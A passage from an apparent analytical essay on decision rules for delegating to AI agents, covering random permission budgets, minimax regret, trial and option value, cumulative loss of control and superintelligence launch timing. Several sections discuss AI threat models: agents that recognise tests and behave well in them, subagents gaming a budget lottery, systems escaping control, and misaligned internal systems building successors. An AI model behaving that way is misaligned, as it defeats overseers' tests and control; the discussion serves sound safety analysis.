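The lottery lowers the worst average loss from 1/4 to 3/16, because the fixed allotment does badly on long jobs and the agent on shorter ones. But the improvement is only on average. An unlucky principal could allot 250 hours to a job that needs 1,000 and lose 0.5625, more than twice the worst loss from always allotting 500. The lottery is therefore easier to recommend for many small jobs than for a choice that a laboratory makes only once.

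He and colleagues then find the best possible rule of this kind. The agent can always take a default amount,

a₀ = b × (1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)).

The agent can never choose an amount between a₀ and 2b − a₀. Sometimes the principal also lets it choose from a range of larger amounts, after drawing the range's lower and upper limits at random. The worst average loss is a₀².

| Bias, b | Worst loss, best fixed rule | Worst average loss, best random rule | Default | Forbidden gap ends at |
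|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 198 hours | 202 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.166 | 408 hours | 592 hours |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.239 | 488 hours | 1,112 hours |

The default works because of the gap between it and the larger amounts. With a bias of 0.5, an agent whose job needs no time at all would like 500 hours. Since 408 and 592 are equally far from 500, it accepts 408, but it would take 450 if that were available. Only an agent with a longer job has a reason to choose the larger amounts. The random rule helps most when the bias is moderate. An agent with a small bias needs little restraint, and for an agent with a bias of 0.8, the larger amounts start above what any job could need.

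The same rule can work as an approval procedure, which suggests how it could apply to an AI agent's permissions. The agent could always use a routine computing budget. It could not ask for slightly more, but it could apply for a much larger budget after seeing the minimum size on offer. A lottery would then either limit it to the routine budget or let it choose any amount in the larger range. If the minimum on offer were 800 hours, an agent with a bias of 0.5 would apply only if its job needed more than about 104 hours.

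This differs from the approval steps that Shavit and colleagues recommend, in which a person considers whether a particular action is safe. Here nobody has to judge the request, because the size of the jump discourages agents with short jobs from applying. But the lottery has to be final, because an agent that could apply again, or have several subagents apply for it, would eventually get the larger budget.

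To use the rule, the principal needs to know only the largest bias the agent could have. If the bias could be anything from zero to that limit, the best rule is the one for an agent at the limit. This partly answers Herrmann and colleagues' objection that a principal rarely knows an AI system's bias, but it can make the principal very cautious. With a cap, it was worth delegating to an agent that had a 10% chance of a bias of 1, but a principal that knew only that the bias might be as high as 1 would allot 500 hours to every job and accept a worst-case loss of 0.25.

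Other assumptions change the form of the rule. If the agent's bias is small on short jobs and grows with the length of the job, it can be best to let the agent choose freely up to a limit drawn at random, with no gap. Knowing just the average job length can also remove the need for a gap. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) also considers an agent that makes several decisions. When the principal knows how often different jobs arise, it can gain from a shared budget that makes the agent give up time on one job to get more on another. McGovern and colleagues find that separate limits do just as well if the principal knows nothing about how the jobs are distributed or related and the agent's bias follows a similar pattern in each.

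These results all concern an agent that wants somewhat too much of something useful. They do not cover an agent that might damage its principal's means of control, and the largest loss from such an agent could be far greater than any in the model.

### Which outcomes and options count

Minimax regret gives opposite answers in versions A and B only because the list of outcomes for B includes a large loss. Someone who wanted a laboratory to refuse version A could therefore add a loss of 1,000 to its list, and someone who wanted the agent created could then add a possible benefit of 2,000. Neither would have to show that the added outcome was likely. Anderson and Zachary conclude that these rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. For example, if a planner sets the levels of three quantities, at most four scenarios determine the answer,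 however many the planner lists.

Listing every conceivable outcome does not solve the problem, because almost any powerful agent could conceivably cause a catastrophe. Such a list may also be impossible to make. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, in which the probabilities are unknown but could in principle be found, from problems too poorly defined for anyone to list what might happen. Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply expected utility to such poorly defined problems. But maximin and minimax regret also need a complete list, and Manski acknowledges that decision theory does not deal with possibilities nobody has thought of.

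Manski answers that a list should be credible, meaning based on plausible theory and the available data. Uuk and colleagues' finding that loss of control is "weakly plausible" could justify putting it on the list, even though the finding doesn't estimate q. This is an advantage over expected value, which nobody can calculate from such a finding without first turning it into a number. But a principal that omits outcomes because they aren't credible is omitting those it considers too unlikely, so it needs a threshold, which raises the same difficulties as any other rule for ignoring small probabilities.

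Giving every outcome the same probability would be worse. The three outcomes in version B average −301, so the principal would refuse to create the agent. If the principal then listed 20 discoveries that could each bring the benefit, the average would rise to about +44, and the principal would create the agent. Maximin and minimax regret do not have this problem, because dividing one outcome into several similar ones leaves the worst outcome and the largest regret unchanged.

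Minimax regret has a different weakness, which Savage's critics noticed early. Adding an option that the principal would never choose can change which of the others has the smallest maximum regret. For example, someone might propose a reckless agent as another way to proceed in version B.

| Option | If the benefit arrives | If nothing happens | If the large loss happens | Largest regret, without the reckless agent | Largest regret, with it |
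|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 1,500 |
| Create the agent | 99 | −1 | −1,001 | 1,001 | 1,401 |
| Create the reckless agent | 1,500 | −1 | −5,000 | does not apply | 5,000 |

The principal refuses to create the ordinary agent when it is the only one proposed, but creates it when the reckless agent is also an option, because refusing then means missing a possible 1,500. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit this effect by submitting projects they do not expect to win. A team that wanted its agent approved could likewise propose a more reckless version alongside it.

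Manski defends the rule in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) by arguing that this behaviour never leads a decision-maker to choose a dominated option, meaning one that another option matches or beats in every outcome. Minimax regret also satisfies a weaker condition, under which a new option can't change the choice between the others if, for every outcome, some existing option is at least as good. The reckless agent is relevant in this sense because it shows how much the principal might gain. These replies show that the rule is coherent, but people can still manipulate it through the options they include, so a laboratory that uses it should let somebody without a stake in the result decide which options to compare.

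A principal's later choices can also conflict with its plans, as with Buchak's theory. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out conditions for a version of minimax regret that avoids such conflicts.

*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that adding options never changes how maximin or worst-case expected value ranks the existing ones. Maximin's great weakness is that it ignores every benefit above the worst outcome. Manski argues that it can even lead a decision-maker to ignore a trial's results, because the worst case may be the same whatever the trial finds. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, considers decisions based on maximin often too conservative.

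Anderson and Zachary compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random from between 0 and 1. Maximin, applied to costs, led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret to 0.329. Someone who knew the scenarios were equally likely and chose the lowest expected cost would have averaged 0.325, so minimax regret did almost as well in these problems without using the probabilities. The comparison did not include rare disasters, for which ignoring probabilities can matter most.

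Rules without probabilities also appeal to planners because a public body that follows a fixed procedure is harder to accuse of picking its probabilities to favour a particular firm. An AI company that estimates the danger of its own product raises the same concern, but it could manipulate a list of scenarios almost as easily as an estimate of q. Worst-case expected value seems the better rule for a dangerous agent if outsiders help to set the range, because it takes account of evidence and makes the disputed numbers public. But it tends to reject version A, which is a reason to use minimax regret for agents that could do little harm.

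### Precaution and robust decision-making

The precautionary principle is a guide to policy rather than a formula. Under the 1992 United Nations climate convention, governments should take measures to prevent or limit climate change, and where the damage could be serious or irreversible, they should not delay because they lack full scientific certainty (IPCC, 2007). For a laboratory considering version B, not knowing q does not justify leaving out safeguards, but the principle doesn't require the laboratory to refuse every agent that could cause harm.

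A stricter version of the principle, which forbids an action until someone shows that it is safe, comes close to maximin. It doesn't settle the choice when refusing is also dangerous. If an agent might either prevent or cause a serious cyberattack, the principle supports both creating the agent and refusing to create it, so the principal has to compare the dangers in some other way.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between caution and hope, where the decision-maker gives a weight α to the best outcome and the remaining weight to the worst. The principal creates the agent if α is above 1% in version A, or above 91% in version B. The weight reflects the principal's temperament rather than the evidence, so the rule can make a disagreement about caution explicit but can't settle it.

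Robert Lempert, of the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues take a different approach called robust decision-making, which aims for better decisions rather than better predictions (Lempert, 2025, *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*). Analysts start with a proposed plan and use a computer model to see how it performs in many possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. People who disagree about the future can then discuss where each plan fails without first agreeing on the probabilities.

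*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) examines how much pollution to put into a lake when too much could ruin it permanently and nobody knows the limit. It compares expected utility and the precautionary principle with three robust approaches: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, doing well enough in a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. The three approaches favour similar plans. Lempert and Collins conclude that such plans can be better than the one with the highest expected utility when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different plans to choose from. The second condition matters for AI, because a laboratory that considers only whether or not to create an agent has too few plans.

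To illustrate the method with Version B, we can vary the chance of the benefit from 0.5% to 10% and q from 0.001% to 1%, then count the combinations in which creating the agent has a positive expected value. The count depends on how we space the values of q. If we space them evenly, about 90% are above 0.1%, whereas logarithmic spacing puts as many between 0.001% and 0.01% as between 0.1% and 1%.

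| Safeguard | Favourable combinations, even spacing | Favourable combinations, logarithmic spacing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 80% |
| Stops the agent in 60% of harmful cases | 74% | 89% |
| Stops the agent in 90% of harmful cases | 89% | 93% |

Without a safeguard, the agent's success percentage is below 50% in one column and well above it in the other, although neither column uses new evidence. Anyone who treats these percentages as the chance of success unknowingly assumes probabilities. The pattern of failures is more useful. Where q is high, a better means of stopping the agent turns many failures into successes, however the values are spaced. Where the chance of the benefit is below 1%, no safeguard helps because the expected benefit is smaller than the certain loss of control, so the laboratory would need a more useful agent.

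## Irreversible steps, trials and waiting

In the discussion so far, the principal has had to make an immediate and permanent decision. In practice, it can often wait, or test the agent where the agent can do little harm, and decide when it knows more. Waiting or testing matters most when creating the agent is irreversible, because the principal can't use what it learns afterwards to undo the decision. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

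Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea in 1974 to analyse the development of natural areas. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may hold valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it holds the information and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting and then turning it into farmland is worth 140 in either case. If the odds are even, a promise to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average, but waiting to find out and then choosing the better use is worth 230. Clearing the forest now is therefore right only if it is worth more than 230. An analyst who compared clearing it now only with keeping it forever would use a threshold of 190, which is 40 too low.

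Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula. For an agent, it becomes

option value = E[max(create, refuse)] − max(E[create], E[refuse]),

where E stands for expected value. The first term is the average result if the principal learns how the agent would turn out and then picks the better option. The second is the result if it picks whichever option looks better now. In version A, the first term is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 and the second is 4, so the option value is 0.95. In version B with q at 1%, creating the agent now is worth −6, so the second term is 0 and the option value is 4.95.

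The option value can't be negative, because a principal can always ignore what it learns. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the formula contains only averages. Even a risk-neutral principal should therefore count the lost chance to act on later knowledge among the disadvantages of an irreversible step.

But the formula omits the losses caused by waiting. If the delay in version A reduced the benefit by more than 19%, the principal would do better to create the agent now. Waiting can also be irreversible, as when people die of a disease that an automated researcher might have cured. The OECD chapter stresses that delay helps only if the principal learns something from it. A laboratory that postpones a launch for a year without studying the agent ends the year with the same estimate of q.

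### What a trial is worth

A trial lets the principal learn without waiting for events. Suppose that in version B, with q at 1%, a trial reduces the principal's payoff by 0.2 and shows perfectly what the agent would do. The principal then creates the agent only in the 5% of cases where it brings the benefit. The trial is worth 0.05 × 99 − 0.2 = 4.75, whereas without it the principal would refuse to create the agent. The principal also no longer needs to know q, because the trial would reveal any disaster in advance.

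But the trial is worthless if it mistakes half of the disasters for benefits. The agent then passes in 5.5% of cases, and one pass in eleven is a disaster. Launching after a pass is worth (10/11) × 99 − (1/11) × 1,001 = −1, or −0.055 averaged over all cases, including those where the agent fails. The principal should therefore refuse even after a pass. Since the trial can't change the decision, running it would only lose the principal the 0.2.

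| Trial in version B, q = 1% | Best use of the result | Value after paying 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the outcome perfectly | Create if the benefit will arrive | +4.75 |
| Shows only whether the large loss will happen | Create unless it will | +3.81 |
| Mistakes a quarter of disasters for benefits | Create after a pass | +2.25 |
| Mistakes half of disasters for benefits | Refuse in any case | −0.20 |

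Most of a trial's value comes from detecting disasters. A trial that could only detect disasters would be worth 3.81, even though the principal would still create many useless agents. The trial is no longer worth running when it misses about 47% of disasters. Disasters that happen during the trial count the same as those it misses, so a realistic trial of a dangerous agent may be a bad idea.

A second trial helps only if it can catch disasters that the first one missed. If each trial independently missed half of the disasters, only a quarter would pass both, and launching after two passes would be worth about 2.2 after deducting for testing. But if the same disasters passed every trial, a hundred passes would be no better than one. This could happen with an agent that recognises tests and behaves well in them, or one that becomes dangerous only when it has more reach than any trial allows.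 A laboratory should therefore ask whether its tests could all miss a disaster for the same reason before it relies on the number of tests the agent has passed.

A small launch can also serve as a trial. Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the usual results about option value need to be modified when people can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing. The case for waiting is weaker if the laboratory can reverse a small launch and would learn something from it that it would not learn by waiting.

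### Many small losses

The certain loss in version A is small compared with the possible benefit, but a laboratory may accept it many times. Suppose it creates fifty such agents, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the laboratory keeps 99% of its remaining control each time it creates an agent, it ends up with 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its original control. Whether the possible benefit justifies this loss depends on how the losses combine.

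| Agents created | Chance of at least one benefit | Control left if losses add | Control left if losses compound | Control left if people regain a tenth of what is missing after each launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 61% | 92% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 37% | 92% |

Losses of control add when each agent takes over a separate piece of work, such as restarting the jobs on one machine. They compound when each agent takes a share of the remaining control, such as a fixed percentage of the decisions people still make. Compounding at a constant rate removes less control than adding, because there is less left to lose each time. The loss is worse if the rate rises, as it might if each new agent made the others harder to check. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, so a laboratory worried about agents working together has to monitor far more than fifty individual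 agents.

Losing control is irreversible when an agent has copied itself elsewhere or nobody remembers how to do the job. People can regain control when they keep the skills, records and permissions needed to take the work back. In the last column, control settles at about 92% however many agents the laboratory creates.

If each loss of control is worth 1 and the losses simply add, fifty agents bring a total loss of 50 and expected benefits of 250, so expected value still favours creating them all. But the last units of control are probably worth more than the first, because they include the power to refuse the next agent. A laboratory that approves agents one at a time will count a loss of 1 each time and never notice that it is losing its ability to stop. It should set a limit on the total loss of control and review the agents together.

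Creating the agents one at a time can also help. Suppose all fifty are attempts at the same discovery, which is worth 100 only once. Creating them all at once is worth 92 − 50 = 42. If the laboratory creates them one at a time and stops after the first success, it needs about 18 on average, and the plan is worth about 74. The difference is option value, which the laboratory gets only if it actually stops.

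### Taking control back

One loss can also lead to others. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, then rely on the misleading result in its next diagnosis. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. If each incident triggers an average of 0.5 others, an initial error leads to an average of two incidents, including the first. If each triggers 0.9, the average total is ten, and at 1 or more there is no finite average. When the number triggered is just below 1, slightly better checking can therefore prevent many errors.

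Yan and colleagues examined records of coding agents to find out whether incidents cluster in practice. In one session, the agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although it had already found the right one in a search. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had inspected the code that contained the step. The researchers fitted models to some sessions and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. Models that used past incidents predicted new ones better than similar models that did not. The same was true of a second dataset of 9,017 decisions, 270 of which were failures.

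This is reasonable evidence that a recent error is a warning sign, but weaker evidence that one error causes the next. A hard task could produce several errors independently, and the comparison models may not have accounted for everything that made a task hard. The labels for the coding incidents were also provisional.

The decision model has two modes. In one, a person directs the work with an AI system's help and chooses how carefully to check it. In the other, the AI system works alone, more cheaply but with more incidents. The person can hand over the work or take it back, but pays for each switch. Yan and colleagues trained a policy that took the history of incidents as input, and tested it in simulations with a score that combined project quality, costs and risk. When the AI system started in charge, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI system in charge throughout.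 When the person started in charge, the policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for never handing over the work.

The best amount of human control varied greatly with the assumptions. With the AI system in charge at the start, people held control 0.9% of the time when the tendency of incidents to trigger others was half the standard level, 46% at the standard level, and 74% at one and a half times the standard level. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75% to 125% of its standard level cut human control from 76% of the time to 14%, while incidents increased and the final quality of the work fell. A principal could therefore give up most of its control because people had become expensive compared with agents, without concluding that the agents were safe.

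These simulations assume that checking reduces the spread of errors and that people notice incidents promptly. Each switch takes a random amount of time, so the model does not cover emergency stops. It suits coding projects much better than version B, where one incident may cause the whole loss. In coding projects, a person who takes over late can usually repair the damage.

### When to launch superintelligence

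The same trade-off between learning and delay arises on a much larger scale with superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die within decades without superintelligence, but medicine developed with its help might keep people as healthy as they were at 20.

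The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

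(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%.

This threshold depends on several strong assumptions: that only people who already exist count, that the thousandth extra year is as valuable as the first, that a successful launch would give everybody the longer life, and that there is no other way to get it. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

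The next model allows for delay. Safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe by a fraction g each year, but people keep dying while they wait. Let p₀ be the initial chance of catastrophe, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The delay that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows the results in years.

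| Yearly fall in risk, g | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Risk below which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 69% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0% |

Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving the launch by a larger proportion than people's risk of dying that year, roughly 2.5%. If an 80% risk falls by 1% in a year, to 79.2%, the chance of survival rises from 20% to 20.8%. That is a proportional gain of 4%, so waiting is better. If a 50% risk falls by 1%, the chance of survival rises only from 50% to 50.5%, a gain of 1%, so launching is better. When safety improves quickly, the launch is soon safe enough, while slow improvement justifies waiting only if the risk is very high. Under the model, launching is better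 even with a 69% chance that everyone dies if safety improves by only 1% a year (last column).

Bostrom then adds further considerations, which change the delay but not the general picture. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the basic delay is 9.4 years. Discounting future years at 3% raises it to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. Concave utility then raises it to 8.4 years.

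Concave utility has a small effect partly because the curvature is mild. The paper uses a utility of lifespan proportional to x^0.74, based on studies of people's choices about health. In the simplest model, this utility lowers the threshold only from 97% to 93%. Someone with that utility and 40 years left to live would accept a coin toss between immediate death and 102 more years. Many people would refuse, and their answers about ordinary medical choices probably don't show how they would value a thousand extra years.

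### A short pause at the end

Safety research may progress much faster once researchers have the actual system to study. Bostrom therefore divides the time after the system becomes available into periods, with risk falling very quickly for some weeks or months, fairly quickly for about a year, and then more and more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment.

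Under the basic formula, if risk is falling by 70% a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above 2%. The threshold is 8% when risk is falling by 25% a year, 32% at 5%, and 54% at 2%. A laboratory whose system starts with a 20% risk should therefore wait while risk is falling fast, and launch when progress slows or the risk falls below the threshold, whichever comes first. In some scenarios it should even hurry to build the system, so that fast safety progress begins earlier. The paper summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

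This advice depends on the expected burst of safety progress, which the paper supports with plausible reasons but no measurements. It also assumes that all of the danger comes from launching the system. If a system could cause a catastrophe while researchers were studying it, or while the laboratory was using it to build a successor, hurrying to build it would create that danger sooner, and the pause would not be a safe time to learn.

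The best length of the pause also depends on how death rates change in the meantime. If ordinary medicine learned to slow ageing, fewer people would die while waiting, so a longer pause would be acceptable. The best pause would be shorter if weaker AI systems made the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people to make biological weapons. The paper works through both cases but does not estimate how likely either is, which matters because better medicine is the main alternative to a risky launch.

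A fixed date is not the best plan if the laboratory can test the system. In the model with tests, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, averaging 50%. The laboratory runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk. These tests are crude. If the laboratory ran the first test immediately, a fail would raise the average estimate from 50% to 80% and a pass would lower it to 20%. A second pass would lower it only to 12%.

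The best policy does better than any launch date chosen in advance because it launches early after repeated passes and waits after failures. It often launches within a year or two. However, the model treats each test as independent, so a system that had learned to pass tests would be launched early and with unjustified confidence. The paper acknowledges that the policy also works only if the laboratory is willing to let a failed test delay the launch.

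Even an ideal pause could go wrong in practice. Work could move to less careful developers or into secret military projects, and a temporary ban could become permanent. The paper regards a pause by a single leading developer as relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up. It does not recommend a particular policy.

### Whose future counts

The restriction to existing people has drawn the most criticism. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's statement of this restriction a "deniability clause", because it lets the paper make a striking case for speed without having to defend it as a recommendation. He also objects that the paper counts people's wellbeing but mostly ignores what they want, including for later generations. He thinks a decision to risk everybody's life needs informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's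 population.

Bostrom has answered similar objections in online discussions of the paper. He does not think the restriction is correct all things considered, but he believes concern for existing people could be one part of a more plausible view. He also considers working out what each part implies useful. He adds that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

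That is a good defence of studying the question, but not of acting on the 97% threshold. Governments can give future people less weight and still think extinction much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Suppose humanity's survival is worth an additional F years of life for each person alive today, whether or not anyone launches superintelligence. The launch is then worthwhile only if (1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F.

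| Value of humanity's survival, F | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,400 years | 49% |
| 14,000 years | 8.8% |
| 1.4 million years | 0.1% |

Superintelligence could also protect future generations from other dangers or improve their lives, which would raise these figures. But someone who cares even moderately about the future will get a very different answer from the paper's and will usually want to wait longer.

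The surgery comparison supports Häggström's point about consent. A surgeon who believes an operation is in the patient's interest still needs permission to perform it. The paper itself finds that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. Even people who cared only about themselves would therefore disagree about the date, and a laboratory cannot settle that disagreement by calculating an average.

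### Gradual adoption

A launch can be gradual. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Even a planner who is indifferent to risk should adopt gradually in this model, because waiting reveals whether the disaster is coming.

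In the example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average, and half of the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it. The damage in each sector is between one and five times its output. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will ever come, from 20% at the start to 13% after ten years and 3% after forty. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up as confidence grows, and is complete after about 40 years if the new technology lets output grow by 2.6% a year instead of 2%.

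If growth is 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong and most of its benefits are so far in the future that a short delay hardly affects their total. Under the model's adoption rule, better technology is a reason for the safest sectors to start sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but for the most dangerous to wait longer, until about year 59 instead of year 43.

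For a laboratory, this suggests expanding an agent's permissions from least to most potential damage, starting with jobs such as watching training runs. Acemoglu and Lensman find that unregulated firms adopt a technology too early when other people bear part of the damage, and may even start with the most harmful uses. Restricting the technology only in the most dangerous sectors until it has a better record would be better than leaving firms unregulated.

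The long timetable depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however much it uses the technology. Gans (2024) examines what happens if regulators instead learn about harms mainly by seeing AI in use. Faster adoption can then be better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if people can reverse the adoption. Both kinds of learning are realistic. People will probably discover how agents mishandle purchases by letting them make purchases, but they should not find out whether an agent can escape control by giving it the chance to escape.

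### Delaying only the public release

A company can delay releasing a system to the public while still using it internally. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues that this can make things worse. Its central concern is an AI system that takes over AI research inside the company and builds its own successors. If that system is misaligned, or serves only a few people, its successors may inherit its goals. By the time a successor is ready for release, it may be too late to stop it, even if it would do direct harm only after release.

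Delaying public release also widens the gap between the systems a company uses and those everyone else has seen. If capabilities double every four months, a four-month delay leaves the company using systems twice as capable as the public's. Outsiders then have less warning of what is coming, fewer good tools for safety research and defending themselves, and less power relative to the company. The essay therefore tentatively opposes delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

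The argument requires most of the danger to arise inside the company. In version B, suppose q is 1% in total and a perfect trial prevents any large loss from public use but lowers the plan's value by 0.2. Internal use begins before the trial. If 0.8 percentage points of the risk come from internal use, the plan is worth 5 − 1 − 8 − 0.2 = −4.2, and the laboratory should not have created the agent. If only 0.2 points come from internal use, the plan is worth +1.8. The trial before release is enough only if the internal risk is below 0.38%.

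For an agent that helps strangers plan cyberattacks, most of the risk probably comes from public use, and delay gives defenders time to prepare. According to the essay, delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but this benefit is likely to shrink or reverse over the following years because society misses the chance to adapt. The essay has little evidence for that forecast. The premise is much more plausible for an automated researcher that works on its own successors, because the laboratory has already given it the authority that matters most.

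A second premise is that internal progress continues at the same speed during the delay. This may be wrong if the company needs revenue from the public to pay for development. Public release can also speed up everyone's research, because competitors can use the system for their own work or train their models on its outputs. The essay calls this possibly the strongest objection and suggests blocking the use of released models for advanced AI research. The block would have to work well, because a release that narrowed the gap by speeding up every laboratory would leave less time to learn about the next system.

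The essay also assumes outsiders will do something useful with early access. A limited release to safety researchers and government officials could provide much of the warning with less risk of misuse, although, according to the essay, it probably wouldn't make the wider public pay attention. Delay might even help indirectly by making it easier to slow internal use later.

These objections weaken the case for immediate release, but they don't justify testing a system only before its public release. The laboratory gives up control when it first lets the system change code, run experiments or train other models, so a trial meant to preserve the option of refusing has to come before that. If the trial finds a danger that exists only in public use, such as help with weapons, the laboratory can reasonably keep using the system internally. If it finds signs that the system works against its principal,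 delaying only the release is the wrong priority, because the laboratory is already exposed when it uses the system for research.

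## Rivals and the choice of baseline

In versions A and B of the example, refusing to create the agent is worth 0, which is right only if nothing happens when the principal refuses. If a laboratory refuses, a competitor may create a similar agent a few months later, and people then get much of the benefit and face much of the danger anyway. In that case, the marginal risk (the risk a system adds to what would exist without it) matters to the laboratory's decision, rather than the absolute risk (the total).

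In version B with q at 1%, creating the agent is worth 5 − 10 − 1 = −6. Suppose a rival has a 90% chance of creating a similar agent, whatever the principal does. Suppose also that the rival's agent would bring the benefit and cause the large loss in exactly the same cases as the principal's, and that having both would add no further benefit or loss. If the principal cares equally about the effects of either agent, refusing is worth 0.9 × (5 − 10) = −4.5. Creating the agent is still worth −6, so it is 1.5 worse than refusing, compared with 6 worse if there were no rival.

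With the rival, the principal's choice adds a harm of 1 instead of 10, but it also adds a benefit of 0.5 instead of 5, and the principal still gives up control worth 1. An agent that was not worth creating without the rival is therefore still not worth creating. An agent that was worth creating can even stop being so. In version A, the principal's agent would now add a benefit of 0.5 for a loss of 1, so the principal should leave creating an agent to the rival.

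The result changes if the benefits and the harms overlap to different degrees. Each cell below shows the added benefit minus the added harm and the lost control.

| | The benefits overlap | Each agent brings its own benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The harms overlap | 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5 | 5 − 1 − 1 = +3 |
| Each agent adds its own harm | 0.5 − 10 − 1 = −10.5 | 5 − 10 − 1 = −6 |

Rivalry justifies creating this agent only if the harm would mostly happen anyway but the benefit would not. In that case, the principal should go ahead if the rival's chance of acting is above 60%. Revenue meets this condition because a customer who pays the rival does not pay the principal, but a cure for a disease does not, because only one laboratory has to find it. For society, though, that revenue is only a transfer, so a laboratory that counts its sales as the benefit will find the argument more convincing than the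 public should.

### The marginal-risk argument

A laboratory that defends a dangerous agent by pointing to its competitors relies on four premises:

1. A rival will create a similar agent.
2. The rival's agent will be no safer.
3. The laboratory's own agent will not hurry the rival.
4. The risks from the two agents do not add up.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined how companies use this reasoning. The brief, written for the research non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to it explicitly or implicitly. The brief is about whether a company may weaken its safeguards because a competitor's are weak, but a company would need the same premises to apply this reasoning to whether it should create an agent at all.

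There is decent evidence that rivals will act. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) notes that xAI, Google and Anthropic released leading models within eight days of one another in November 2025. It is harder to know whether a rival's system is comparable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold for stronger safeguards. A company knows less about a competitor's model, and Williams and colleagues warn that published results may exaggerate performance or come from tests that are not comparable. If the rival would need another year, refusing gives people that year to study the danger.

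Judging a rival's safety is harder still. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and watching a model's behaviour may not reveal everything its developer did before release. Two different training methods can also work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards, and may overrate them. A mistake about the rival can be serious. If the rival's agent had only a 0.2% chance of causing the large loss, and the benefits and harms otherwise overlapped, creating the principal's agent would make matters worse by 8.7 instead of 1.5.

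The premise that one's own work does not hurry the rival is probably the weakest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", despite having good reason, as Anthropic's chief executive, to wish otherwise. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive declared a "Code Red" and moved staff and money to speed up the company's response. The cluster of releases in November 2025 may also reflect rivals reacting to one another, so it is poor evidence that their plans are fixed. Suppose the principal's agent led the rival to cut corners, raising the rival's chance of causing the large loss from 1% to 2%. Even with complete overlap, creating the agent would then make matters worse by 10.5.

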